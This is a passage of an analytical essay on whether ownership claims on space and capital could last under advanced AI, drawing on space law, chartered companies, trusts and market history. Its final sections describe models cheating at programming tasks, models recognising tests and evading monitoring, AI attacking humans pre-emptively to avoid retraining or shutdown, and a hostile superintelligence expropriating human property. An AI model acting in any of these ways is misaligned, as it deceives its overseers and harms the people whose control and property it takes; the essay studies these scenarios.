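Suppose a Delaware company, with US approval, sends robots to an asteroid one kilometre across and turns half of its mass into solar collectors. At two tonnes per cubic metre, the asteroid weighs about a billion tonnes. If the collectors weigh one kilogram per square metre, they would cover 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. At Earth's distance from the Sun and 20% efficiency, they would generate about seven times as much power as humanity now uses. They would still catch only about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

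| Part of the project | Does the company own it? |
|---|---|
| Robots and spacecraft from Earth | Yes, since being in space does not affect ownership under the treaty |
| Rock that the robots have removed | Yes, under American law |
| Collectors made from that rock | Probably, as products of material it owns |
| Rock still in the asteroid | No |
| The collectors' orbits | No |
| Sunlight | No, but it owns the electricity |

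The third row is less certain than it looks, because the treaty protects ownership of objects launched into space or built on a celestial body. Collectors that robots assemble in open space from asteroid rock don't clearly fit either description. Freeland and Ahmed's draft lists the registration of objects built from space resources as a topic to address later.

The fourth row matters less as extraction proceeds. The United States Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023) defines an asteroid resource as something "found on or within a single asteroid", so the law covers the contents and not the asteroid itself. But once the robots have removed all the contents, the company has everything the asteroid contained, and no asteroid is left for anyone else to use, even though the company never had title to it. For long-run resources, this is a serious weakness in the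 distinction between material and territory, because with good enough machines a right to extract without limit is worth almost as much as ownership.

A rival American company could sue in an American court for a share of the extracted rock, but would presumably lose. A foreign company would have to persuade its own government to act. That government could request consultations under Article IX, which requires states to pay due regard to one another's interests and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. It could also argue that the United States had breached Article II by approving the removal of an entire celestial body. Parties to the Moon Agreement would have further grounds to object, although it does not bind the United States.

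None of these governments could easily force a decision. The United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since 1986, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council. Other states could refuse to let the company sell its electricity or metal in their markets. That would hurt the company if its customers were on Earth, but not if it used the power in space to run its own computers.

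The company would also struggle to stop a competitor from parking collectors between its own collectors and the Sun. The competitor would not have taken or damaged the company's property, and nobody owns sunlight. The company's government could call this harmful interference and request consultations, but the treaty has no rule for who must move. The UN draft would not help either, because its bracketed definition of space resources leaves out solar energy, by far the largest resource in the solar system.

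### Where the law runs out

A company may not need legal title to a site if nobody can make it leave. In 2016, the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how the first state to reach a ridge on the Moon could occupy it without claiming it. A few ridges near the Moon's poles receive sunlight almost all the time, which makes them very good sites for solar power. If a state laid a long wire along one of them as a radio telescope, any equipment nearby would disturb the measurements, so other states would have to keep away to avoid harmful interference.

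The same could happen around the Sun. Commenters on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* discuss a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors large enough to catch much of a star's light. One describes a country building up mining and manufacturing in space, slowly and quietly, until it is too far ahead for others to catch up. Each collector would be an ordinary object that its owner may lawfully keep, but together they would give the owner control of the Sun's energy. A company could do the same under the supervision of a friendly state.

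A government can also withdraw from the treaty under Article XVI by giving a year's notice. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which binds states even outside the treaty, but custom is a weak restraint on a government that has decided to leave. Such a government could then grant land on Mars by charter, as European monarchs once granted land overseas to trading companies. Its courts would uphold the title but other states would not, so the owner's security would depend on the balance of force between the states.

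No state has yet left the Outer Space Treaty, and one that did would free its rivals from their obligation to it under Article II not to claim territory in space. While several states can reach a place, each has some reason to keep the rule that stops the others from claiming it. A state so far ahead that it no longer fears anyone's claims would lose that reason, and a single AI developer might own a large part of the economy in that same situation.

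Beyond the solar system, distance defeats enforcement even if every government wants it. News of a trespass at a distance of D light-years takes D years to reach Earth. If a ship then sets out at a fraction v of the speed of light,

years from trespass to arrival = D × (1 + 1/v).

If a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed set out when news of a trespass arrived, it would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun about 46 years after the trespass, and a star 1,000 light-years away 11,000 years after. A trespasser whose factories copied themselves every year would have filled the star system long before then.

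Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which AI development goes unusually well. Every probe sent to settle another star would carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought reasons that nobody could punish a violation afterwards, so the enforcers have to prevent it, which means they have to be everywhere rather than in a distant capital.

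The proposal would remove the delay in the formula, because an enforcer would already be there when a trespass began. But the watchmen would have to keep the same aims for millions of years, defeat any system the colonists built to evade them, and agree on who owned what. If even one probe left without a watchman and its descendants copied themselves, the arrangement could fail over a large region. The proposal is most useful for showing how much a claim on distant galaxies depends on machines that enforce it reliably.

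### Deciding who gets what in advance

The cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to *Space governance*, an 80,000 Hours profile by the researcher Fin Moorhouse. SpaceX is aiming for about $10. Moorhouse argues for working out how to allocate property in space before anyone can take it.

The table applies four possible rules to the investor in the worked illustration, who owns 0.025% of the world's capital, and to someone who owns nothing.

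| Rule | Investor | Person with no capital |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to wealth | 5 million galaxies | 0 |
| Half by wealth, half in equal shares | 2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No private title for anyone | 0 | 0 |

The choice of rule matters far more to the investor than dilution or the developer's profit margin. There also seems to be room for a bargain. In the second row, the investor gives up half of an enormous claim, and everyone else goes from nothing to more than a galaxy each.

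Institutions could also manage the sharing of space resources. In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, the philosopher Ternier compares two models for resources near Earth. One gives mining rights to states, much as the International Telecommunication Union allots radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ternier tends to favour the other, which follows the rules for deep-sea mining, where an international authority controls access to the seabed and shares out the benefits. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) goes further and argues for defending space as a commons against companies and rich countries that want to privatise its land and resources.

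The seabed is a discouraging precedent. The International Seabed Authority, established in 1994, had still not finished its rules for commercial mining three decades later. The United States never joined the convention that created it, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

The main argument for settling the matter early is that people agree more easily on a fair division before they know who will win. The Outer Space Treaty supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted its ban on claiming the Moon while each still feared that the other would land first. The Moon Agreement was also early, but the powers that would have had to share the proceeds refused to join. The 1967 treaty stopped everyone from taking territory, which is much easier to agree on than a rule for handing it out.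 There may also be little time left to agree before the likely winners are known, since SpaceX already combines a leading rocket business with an AI developer.

An early division could also make present inequality permanent. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the future in *AI 2040*, where property rights over cosmic resources reflect the distribution of wealth before advanced AI and some people buy up other people's galaxies. The losers would be rich by 2026 standards. The post counts the scenario as a whole among the best few percent of outcomes but does not accept a permanent underclass as the default. Equal shares would not fully answer this objection if people could sell them, since anyone who sold when they needed money would have no share to pass on.

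Others doubt that early work on the question is worthwhile. They argue that if AI systems escape human control, no human agreement about galaxies will matter, and if all goes well, wiser people with better advisers can write better rules later. But there are possible outcomes between these two. For example, AI might faithfully serve only one company or government, and rules already in place could then be the only obstacle to that company or government seizing galaxies for itself.

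Temporary rules avoid part of this dilemma. *how to make the future better* suggests norms that expire, or that take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The second trigger would need a careful definition of the space economy. Estimates that include satellite television and navigation already put it at around $600 billion, more than half of the threshold of about $1.1 trillion (1% of world output).

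Such norms could cover resources outside the solar system without restricting mining inside it. A ban on interstellar probes, for instance, would sacrifice very little, since so few galaxies become unreachable in a century, and it would postpone the decision about who owns the rest. It would also apply before launch, the only time governments can still enforce anything. Inspectors can visit a launch site or a factory on the Moon, but they cannot catch a probe that has a few years' head start at close to the speed of light.

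## What happened to very old claims on land and wealth

No company has yet tried to enforce title to land on another planet, but European governments used to grant companies territory that nobody in Europe had mapped. What happened to those companies, and to fortunes whose owners tried to preserve them for centuries, helps show how long large claims last. These cases are relevant to the third condition for a lasting claim, that the holder keeps reinvesting, and to the last two, which concern title and whether others respect it.

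### The Hudson's Bay Company

King Charles II of England granted Rupert's Land to the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. It covered all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, about 1.5 million square miles, or more than a third of modern Canada. Neither the king nor the shareholders knew how large the territory was. The company also received an exclusive right to trade there, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Rupert's Land Transfer*.

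The grant rested on the convenient legal theory that sovereignty over North America included outright ownership of all its land. Martin explains in *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?* that British officials held this view, although English law had not recognised such a royal power since the Norman Conquest. First Nations, the region's indigenous peoples, went on living there and sold furs to the company's trading posts.

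The company had trouble enforcing even its trade monopoly. Traders from Montreal ignored it for decades, until the company merged with its main rival in 1821. In 1849, a company court convicted Guillaume Sayer of trading furs illegally. Sayer belonged to the Métis, a people of mixed indigenous and European descent, and several hundred armed Métis had gathered outside the courthouse. The court released him without punishment, and the monopoly there was effectively over.

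Twenty years later, under pressure from the British government, the company gave up the territory to Canada for £300,000, about a penny for every 13 acres. It kept 50,000 acres around its posts and a twentieth of the "Fertile Belt", the farmland between the American border and the North Saskatchewan River. Ross, in *The Records of the Hudson's Bay Company Land Department, 1879-1963*, puts the total at almost seven million acres, or 0.7% of the original grant. The surrender terms, in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, gave the company 50 years to claim its twentieth. It could claim land in each district as Canada opened it for settlement, and a draw decided which blocks it got.

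On the same terms, the investor in the worked example would give up 5 million galaxies and keep about 36,000, plus some cash. But comparing by area understates what the shareholders kept, because farmland was worth far more than forest and tundra. The company sold its land to settlers over the following decades at a good profit.

By the twenty-first century the company was a chain of department stores. Its controlling shareholders bought out the public for C$11 a share in 2020. In March 2025 it sought protection from creditors, whom it owed about C$1 billion. That June it closed its last stores and sold its name to another retailer for C$30 million. Its last shareholders were left with nothing, 155 years after the company's claim to Rupert's Land ended.

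### The East India companies

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading business and by the early nineteenth century ruled much of India with its own army. Parliament tightened its control of the company in stages. In 1833 it ended the company's trade and fixed the dividend at 10.5% a year, payable from Indian taxes, which made the stock more like a government bond than a claim on whatever profits the empire produced. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over the company's territory. The shareholders did well, and in 1874 the government bought them out at £200 for every £100 of stock.

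The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, conquered territory in what is now Indonesia. It ran up enormous debts after a war with Britain in the 1780s. The Dutch state took control of it in 1796, let its charter lapse at the end of 1799 and kept the colonies.

| Company | Years of claim to territory | How the claim ended | What shareholders got for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's Bay | 1670–1870 | Sale under government pressure | £300,000 and 0.7% of the land |
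| English East India | 1765–1858 | Takeover by the Crown | A fixed dividend, then twice the face value of their stock |
| Dutch East India | 1600s–1799 | Takeover of an insolvent company by the state | Almost nothing |

In each case, the government that had chartered the company, or a successor government, ended the claim. Shareholders fared better when the company was still solvent and the government preferred to negotiate rather than seize the claim. Three companies are too few to estimate a probability from, but they are most of the historical cases of shareholders owning territory on this scale.

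Some smaller claims have lasted much longer. In 1677, seven years after the Hudson's Bay charter, Sir Thomas Grosvenor married the heiress to about 500 acres of fields outside London. The land became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family still owns much of it. But a 1967 law let many long-term tenants buy their houses from landlords like the Grosvenors. The family's trustees challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1986.

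### How the law lets wealth outlive its owner

A corporation can hold property forever because it does not die. Medieval kings saw this as a problem because an heir owed the lord a payment when a landowner died, and the Church had no heirs. Edward I of England banned gifts of land to the Church in 1279, though his successors often sold exemptions. Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s and took their land.

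Families used the fee tail, or entail, to pass land from heir to heir and prevent any heir from selling it. In the fifteenth century, English courts began letting owners break entails through lawsuits in which both sides had agreed on the result in advance. Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago.

In a trust, trustees own property and manage it for other people, the beneficiaries. In English law, the rule against perpetuities, which dates from the late seventeenth century, limited how far into the future a trust could reach. Under the traditional rule, a future gift is valid only if it is certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the trust began. A trust for "my first descendant to set foot on Mars" would fail, since that person might not land until centuries after everyone alive when the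 trust began had died.

Charities may last forever, and some have compounded money successfully. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen over the next 200 years. By the end, Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, even though the cities had spent part of the money after the first century, as Franklin had instructed.

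### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, tried something similar for his own family with a much larger sum. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes the case. Thellusson died in 1797 with about £800,000. He provided for his wife and children and left some £600,000 in trust, more than the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in a famous loan seven years earlier. The trustees had to spend all the income on more land until every son, grandson and great-grandchild alive or conceived when he died had also died. The estate would then go to the eldest male descendant of each of his three sons.

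Under Thellusson's will, nobody alive in 1797 could ever receive the accumulated fortune. One calculation put it at more than £19 million after 70 years at 5% interest. His family sued within nine months, but the will complied with the rule against perpetuities and the courts upheld it. The judge in the first case, Lord Loughborough, called the will unkind but said he had no power to make new law. As Lord Chancellor, he then introduced a bill in Parliament to stop anyone from copying the will. One supporter of the bill warned that so much property in one person's hands would be "to the danger and injury of the State".

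The Accumulations Act of 1800 limited how long a trust could add its income to its capital. The main permitted periods were the giver's lifetime, 21 years after the giver's death, or the years until a beneficiary came of age. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which continued until the last of nine qualifying descendants died in 1856. By 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, which was less than it had been worth at the start.

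Legal costs cannot fully explain why the estate grew so little, though many accounts blame the lawyers. The litigation produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. The estate began with about £600,000 and an income of almost £20,000 a year, a return of about 3.3%. Reinvesting all the income at that rate for 59 years would have produced about £4 million. Even if the trustees had paid every legal bill on the first day, the remaining £450,000 would have grown to about £3 million. Most of the income must therefore have gone on something other than profitable new land.

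Parliament acted on a forecast that turned out to be wrong by a factor of almost forty. That error should not reassure an AI developer's shareholders much, because it means that a legislature acted before the fortune appeared.

Legislators have since relaxed these limits. In 2009 the UK Parliament gave new private trusts in England and Wales a fixed life of up to 125 years and let them accumulate income throughout. South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and Delaware did so for most trust property in 1995. Many other American states followed, partly to attract trust business. Federal tax law added to the demand for long-lasting trusts by letting each person put a limited sum, now $15 million, in trust to pass down the generations without further transfer taxes.

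If a $15 million trust grew by 3% a year after inflation, taxes and payments to beneficiaries, it would hold about $106 billion after 300 years. Nobody knows whether legislators would leave such trusts alone, because trusts under South Dakota's law have existed for less time than Thellusson's trust did.

The Scottish Law Commission concluded in 2010 that the original worry behind the Act, that huge estates bring political power, no longer justified the rule. This is plausible for ordinary family trusts, but the worry would be valid again if one family's trust could come to own a noticeable part of the world.

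### Stock markets that disappeared

Old fortunes could also grow through ordinary shares, if the stock market survived. In *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculate that a dollar invested in American shares in 1900, with dividends reinvested, had grown 3,296-fold after inflation by the end of 2025. Shares also returned more than bonds and short-term government debt in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

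Their data also include markets where investors lost everything. Investment Officer, a trade publication, lists Russia in 1917 and 2022 and China in 1949. In 1900, Russia's stock market was one of the world's largest, just behind Germany's, according to MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom*. The Russian and Chinese revolutions abolished private ownership of large companies. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, index providers wrote Russian shares down to zero because foreigners could no longer trade them, but Russian investors kept their shares.

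American returns are a poor guide to what an investor in 1900 should have expected. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collects share-price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. At those rates, which exclude dividends, an investment in the United States would have ended up worth 13 times as much as an equal initial investment in the median country.

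An earlier version of the study, summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), also measured how much failed markets affect a global investor's returns. An index that counted each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35% a year. An index that included the failures, and assumed that each failed market lost half its value, rose by 4.74% a year. Over 75 years, the difference would leave an investor with about a third less.

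Spreading investments between countries protected people against most of the damage. Losing 5% of a fortune in one revolution lowers its average growth over 126 years by only 0.04 percentage points a year. Someone whose whole fortune is in one AI developer is more like an investor who owned only Russian shares in 1917. If a few developers came to own most of the world's capital, investors would have few other assets to spread their money across.

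Shareholders could also do well in an industry that shrank. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% now, yet Dimson and colleagues find that railway shares beat the overall market. Both were possible because newer industries entered the market by selling new shares, while railway shareholders collected dividends they could reinvest.

At ordinary returns, one person's fortune could have grown to 5% of world wealth, the share that the worked illustration assumes for a whole company. Andrew Carnegie received about $225 million for his share of his steel company in 1901. If he had put it all into American shares, and he and his successors had reinvested everything without paying tax, the fund would now hold roughly $25 trillion, about 5% of world household wealth. This is an upper limit, because a fund that large would have lowered its own returns. Carnegie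 actually gave away about nine tenths of his fortune.

### Families over six centuries

Florence is one of the few places with records that cover the same families for long enough to show how fast wealth fades. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares a tax census of 1427 with the city's tax records for 2011. Barone and Mocetti could not trace family trees, so they linked people by surname. About 800 surnames appeared in both sets of records, covering 52,000 taxpayers in 2011. They estimated how rich each surname's holders were in 1427, then tested whether that predicted the earnings and property of people with the same surname in 2011.

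The advantage of having a wealthy surname has persisted slightly since 1427. People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile for wealth that year have about 12% more property today than those whose surname ranked at the 10th. For earnings, the equivalent gap is 5%. When Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

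Their estimate for wealth is an elasticity of between 0.02 and 0.03. Taking the middle of that range,

ratio of wealth in 2011 = (ratio of wealth in 1427)^0.025.

If one family was 100 times as rich as another in 1427, its descendants would be about 12% richer than the other family's. In the simplest growth models, fortunes keep their relative sizes, so its descendants would still be 100 times as rich.

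Economists still found the result surprising because they had expected even less to remain. If a generation is 30 years, an exponent of 0.025 after almost 20 generations means that about 83% of a family's advantage passed from each generation to the next. If only half had passed on each time, the exponent would be close to one in a million. Barone and Mocetti suggest that people in preindustrial Florence hardly moved up or down, which would have preserved the advantage for longer.

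The data are limited evidence about claims of this kind because they omit families that left Florence or died out, and they count newcomers with an old Florentine surname as descendants. The estimate also measures wealth per person. A family could keep a large fraction of the city's wealth but divide it among a thousand descendants, leaving each with ordinary wealth.

After the 1949 revolution, the Chinese Communist government took land from its owners and gave it to poorer peasants. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* summarises research comparing families that belonged to the elite before the revolution with those that did not. The elite's children earned 18% less a year than other people's children. The elite's grandchildren, who grew up when China tolerated more inequality, earn about 16% more than other grandchildren and have about 10% more years of schooling.

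Something similar happened after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, find that elite families kept their status even though the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time. Families more exposed to the violence turned to civil service careers, which required passing examinations, and handed this ambition down to their children.

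These recoveries are weak evidence that claims on capital last. The Chinese landowners' grandchildren did well at school and in jobs without getting the land back, probably because their families passed on skills and ambition that no government could confiscate. Trammell and Patel expect inherited knowledge and culture to stop affecting income under full automation, which would prevent this kind of recovery.

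### Which causes of decay AI might remove

Old claims on land and wealth decayed for reasons that may not last. Christiano listed some of these reasons, and Trammell and Patel add that AI might make the world more stable, let people control what their heirs do with wealth, or even keep the owners themselves alive.

A machine manager of the kind Christiano described could keep heirs from spending a fortune, and would probably have reinvested the Thellusson trust's rents properly. But the trust would then have grown closer to the £19 million that alarmed Parliament, and legislators would have had a stronger reason to break it up.

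The traditional rule against perpetuities measures time by the lives of people alive when a trust begins, so longer lives would let trusts last longer. Thellusson's trust was to accumulate until the last of nine descendants died, and if one of them had never died, it would still be accumulating today. Fixed limits, such as England's 125 years, would avoid this problem.

Dependence on workers helped to end the power of both British companies. The Hudson's Bay Company could not punish Sayer because it had too few people at Red River to confront the Métis, and the East India Company lost India after its own soldiers rebelled. Machines could guard a territory without sympathising with the people in it, as long as the owner kept control of them.

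AI's effect on war and revolution is harder to judge. It might help governments prevent them, or it might start new ones by taking away most people's income. The most common cause of loss in these cases was a decision by the state that had created or protected the claim, and AI would not obviously prevent such decisions. For that, the owner would need influence over the state, or the state would have to lose the ability to act.

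### When a new kind of power arrived

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people losing property to other people in societies much like their own. Stock-market data start only in 1900, and the Florentine families lived through changes of government in which each new regime still needed merchants, lawyers and taxpayers. None of these sources can show how often property survives when power passes to a new kind of actor that does not need the old owners.

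The people who held Rupert's Land before 1670 come closer to that situation. The company acknowledged their claims at times. When it granted a large tract to Lord Selkirk in 1811, the deed left him to extinguish the "Indian titles", according to the Manitoba Historical Society's *Lord Selkirk's Deed from the Hudson's Bay Company*. But when the company sold its rights to Canada, neither side consulted the First Nations or the Métis.

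The Métis resisted and formed their own government at Red River. The company had signed the deed of surrender in November 1869, but the disruption delayed the transfer until July 1870, according to the Manitoba Museum. The resistance won the Métis a province, Manitoba, and a promise of 1.4 million acres for their children, much of which the children never received. In the 1870s, First Nations on the prairies signed treaties that gave them reserves and small yearly payments in return for the rest of the land. Canada still pays $5 per person a year under most of these treaties, but inflation over the past 150 years has destroyed nearly all of the payment's value.

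First Nations kept practical possession of the land for most of the two centuries that the company nominally owned it, because the fur trade depended on their work. They lost most of it within about a decade of the sale, when the new owner wanted the land for farms and no longer needed the furs.

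## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Under full automation, human shareholders would have less protection than First Nations had during the fur trade, because AI systems would do the work, manage the companies and probably guard the property. A shareholder's claim would last only as long as those systems honoured it.

Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality depends on private property surviving. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows if several assumptions they leave unstated hold: people remain the main owners of capital, they still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems can outthink them, and everyone respects private property at any scale, including whole galaxies. He finds these assumptions much harder to accept than the reasoning.

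### Why a stronger AI might ignore human title

A share is an entry in a register that has value because courts, police and ultimately soldiers will enforce it. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything, might be stronger than all of them combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom thezvi quotes, compares human ownership claims to waving at the sea an index card that reads "I OWN YOU". Critics of the galaxy forecasts compare the AI's human owners to the Aztecs, who had gold but could not keep it from the Spanish.

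A superintelligence could ignore people's property rights, but whether it would depends on its goals. Critics expect an AI with goals of its own to use the universe for them rather than hand it to people who might later replace it. This is a good argument about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. An AI whose goal was to carry out people's lawful instructions would have no such reason to take anything.

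A superintelligence could still end up owning everything without ever breaking a law. People already sign contracts they regret, and an AI that understood them far better than they understood it could offer bad bargains that they would accept. Courts can set aside a contract if one side lacked the mental capacity to understand it, and an owner can put assets in a trust that forbids selling them, but these protections depend on a judge recognising the trick and a trustee resisting it. Even an owner who lost just 1% of the remaining holding each year through bad bargains would have about 1% of the original left after 460 years, long before anyone could settle a distant galaxy.

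A benevolent AI might not protect shareholders either. If it cared about everybody's interests, it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it became powerful. People plan their lives around their property, which is a good reason to let them keep their homes, but not much reason to give one early investor 5 million galaxies and the neighbours none. This argument assumes that the AI acts on its own view of what is good, which is mostly not what developers aim for.

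### AI that follows its instructions and the law

AI developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to follow them. Scott Alexander accepts that a misaligned AI would leave shareholders with nothing, but he thinks there is a good chance that AI trained in this way would continue to respect existing property rights.

He expects the instructions to still resemble what an employer would tell a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to some kind of board on certain matters. He doubts developers will have time to replace this approach between the first AI that can do a remote worker's job and superintelligence. If the training works, superintelligent AI would obey the law and give governments good advice, and courts and share registers would keep operating. The people who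 run AI companies and governments are also mostly rich, so they would be unlikely to want to abolish money.

One premise is that training makes a model want to follow its instructions. Critics point out that models cheat at programming tasks without being instructed to. They conclude that the models have not adopted the rules and may drop others when it suits them. Defenders reply that developers accidentally rewarded the cheating during training, and that changing the training prompts greatly reduces it. This explains the cheating, but it also means that a model learns what its training rewards, even when that conflicts with the developer's published instructions.

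The other premise is that the instructions would protect property. The version of the Model Spec that critics discussed in early 2026 dealt mostly with users' requests and included an instruction that models not act as enforcers of law or morality. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation, which fits more capable systems better. An AI that obeyed the law would still protect a shareholder's title only as long as the law did, and it would help to collect a 90% tax on large fortunes if a legislature imposed one.

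Alignment tests from late 2026 can count against Alexander's forecast but can't confirm it. They can reveal a model cheating, concealing a problem or evading monitoring, and each case makes it less likely that training instils the rules. Good results are weaker evidence, because recent models often recognise when they are being tested and because people can still switch them off. No test can safely show what a model would do if it could take everyone's property and nobody could stop it.

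### Keeping the rights and losing the assets

People could also lose nearly everything even if everyone respected their property rights. Beren argued in 2024 that owning all the capital at the start would not keep people in charge. Thezvi describes how people might lose the capital itself. If AI systems can own property, the best returns will go to the systems whose job is to earn them, and those systems will end up with all the capital. Denying AI systems property rights would cause other problems, because they would find it hard to trade and most of the economy would operate outside the property system.

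The same arithmetic of saving that lets a patient investor gain on other people would let AI systems gain on people in general. Suppose that people start with 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems with 1%, and that human wealth grows by 10% a year and AI wealth by 30%. People would own half of the total after about 28 years and 1% after 55, though by then they would be about 190 times as rich as at the start. Even if nobody stole anything, an investor who kept the same share of human wealth over those 55 years would see a claim on 5 million galaxies shrink to about 50,000.

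This result holds only if AI systems own wealth themselves. If every AI system worked for a human owner and handed over its earnings, the owner would receive its high returns. Thezvi doubts that such ownership would mean much, since the owner could no longer keep up with the AI's decisions.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit expects people who lose their wealth to lose power too, according to thezvi's summary of his reply to Trammell and Patel. In his view, as the human share of capital goes to zero, the human share of useful military force does too. People can then no longer back their demands with threats and lose control of the state. Kulveit treats the belief that AI shares will always be valuable as "cope" for people who have given up on the value of their own labour.

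Kulveit's sequence would take time, and a state that people still controlled could interrupt it by taxing or capping AI systems' wealth. In the example above, though, human wealth would grow by 10% a year throughout the period when action was easiest, so few voters would feel that they were losing anything.

### Why a hostile AI might take less than everything

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. If a government can punish theft, and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong to punish.

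| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a little, so that people stay | Takes everything, and people move to a rival that takes less |
| One AI dominates and nobody can leave | Taxes people, but leaves enough for them to keep producing | Takes everything, then whatever people still produce |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for goods that people have yet to make | Ignores people, who produce only enough to live on |

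In the first two cases, restraint pays if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

S is what the AI gets this year if it takes everything, and s is what it can then take in each later year. T is what it gets every year if it instead takes only part, as a tax. δ is how much it values next year's income relative to this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax rather than take everything when δ is at least two thirds.

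Thompson expects AI to pass this test easily because it has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. But developers replace their models often. If an AI thought there was a 50% chance that a rival or a newer model would displace it within a year, its δ would be at most 0.5, and it would take everything now.

The inequality also depends on people producing something that the AI would need more resources to get without them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, since even an AI better than people at making zinc might have more valuable uses for its computing power. Under full automation, however, the AI could seize the mines and run them with its own machines. If that brought in 40 a year, s would equal T, and the AI would gain by taking everything, however patient it was.

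Shareholders would be worse off than workers even if human work stayed valuable. Thompson's AI leaves people something so that they will keep producing, but someone who only owns a mine or a galaxy adds nothing to its output. The AI could therefore take all such property without reducing what it could take the next year. Owners could not move a galaxy to a rival's territory, and they could not threaten to withhold it, because it already exists. Their saving might help pay for new machines, but the AI could do that saving itself.

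Thompson notes that slavery also fits his model. A patient slave-owning AI would give people food, healthcare and education if these raised their output. So an AI could behave as he predicts and avoid the worst outcomes for humanity while leaving people no property.

### Giving AI systems property of their own

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing AI systems' incentives by giving them the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property, and a developer that finds the system pursuing the wrong goals has a strong reason to retrain it or switch it off. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and so do people who expect the AI to attack.

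Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with a simple game. An attack means an attempt to disable the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 from peace.

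A simple right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Such a right benefits the AI at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later, and an AI that foresaw this would attack anyway. The right also works only for some payoffs. If a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 for it to prefer obeying. People would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, so they would have no reason to offer the deal.

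Trade can make both sides better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an enforceable contract would stop either side from taking the benefit without giving anything in return. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 a side could gain from a one-time attack. But trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than it could have by attacking.

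That figure includes no discount for later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges required, but with a constant gain of 3 it can make the target unreachable. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 today, and attacking is worth more. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With daily trade, that limit is about 20% a year, which is easy to meet. With one exchange a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough unless the gains grew.

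Each side also has to trust the other. If continued trade is worth V in total and the AI believes that humans will trade with probability p, trading is the better choice only if

p > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

When V is barely above 5,000, peace is the AI's better choice only if it is almost certain that humans won't attack. At 6,000, it needs to think humans are more likely than not to stay peaceful, and at 14,000 a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore value legal rights partly as a signal. Passing the law would show the AI that people understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them.

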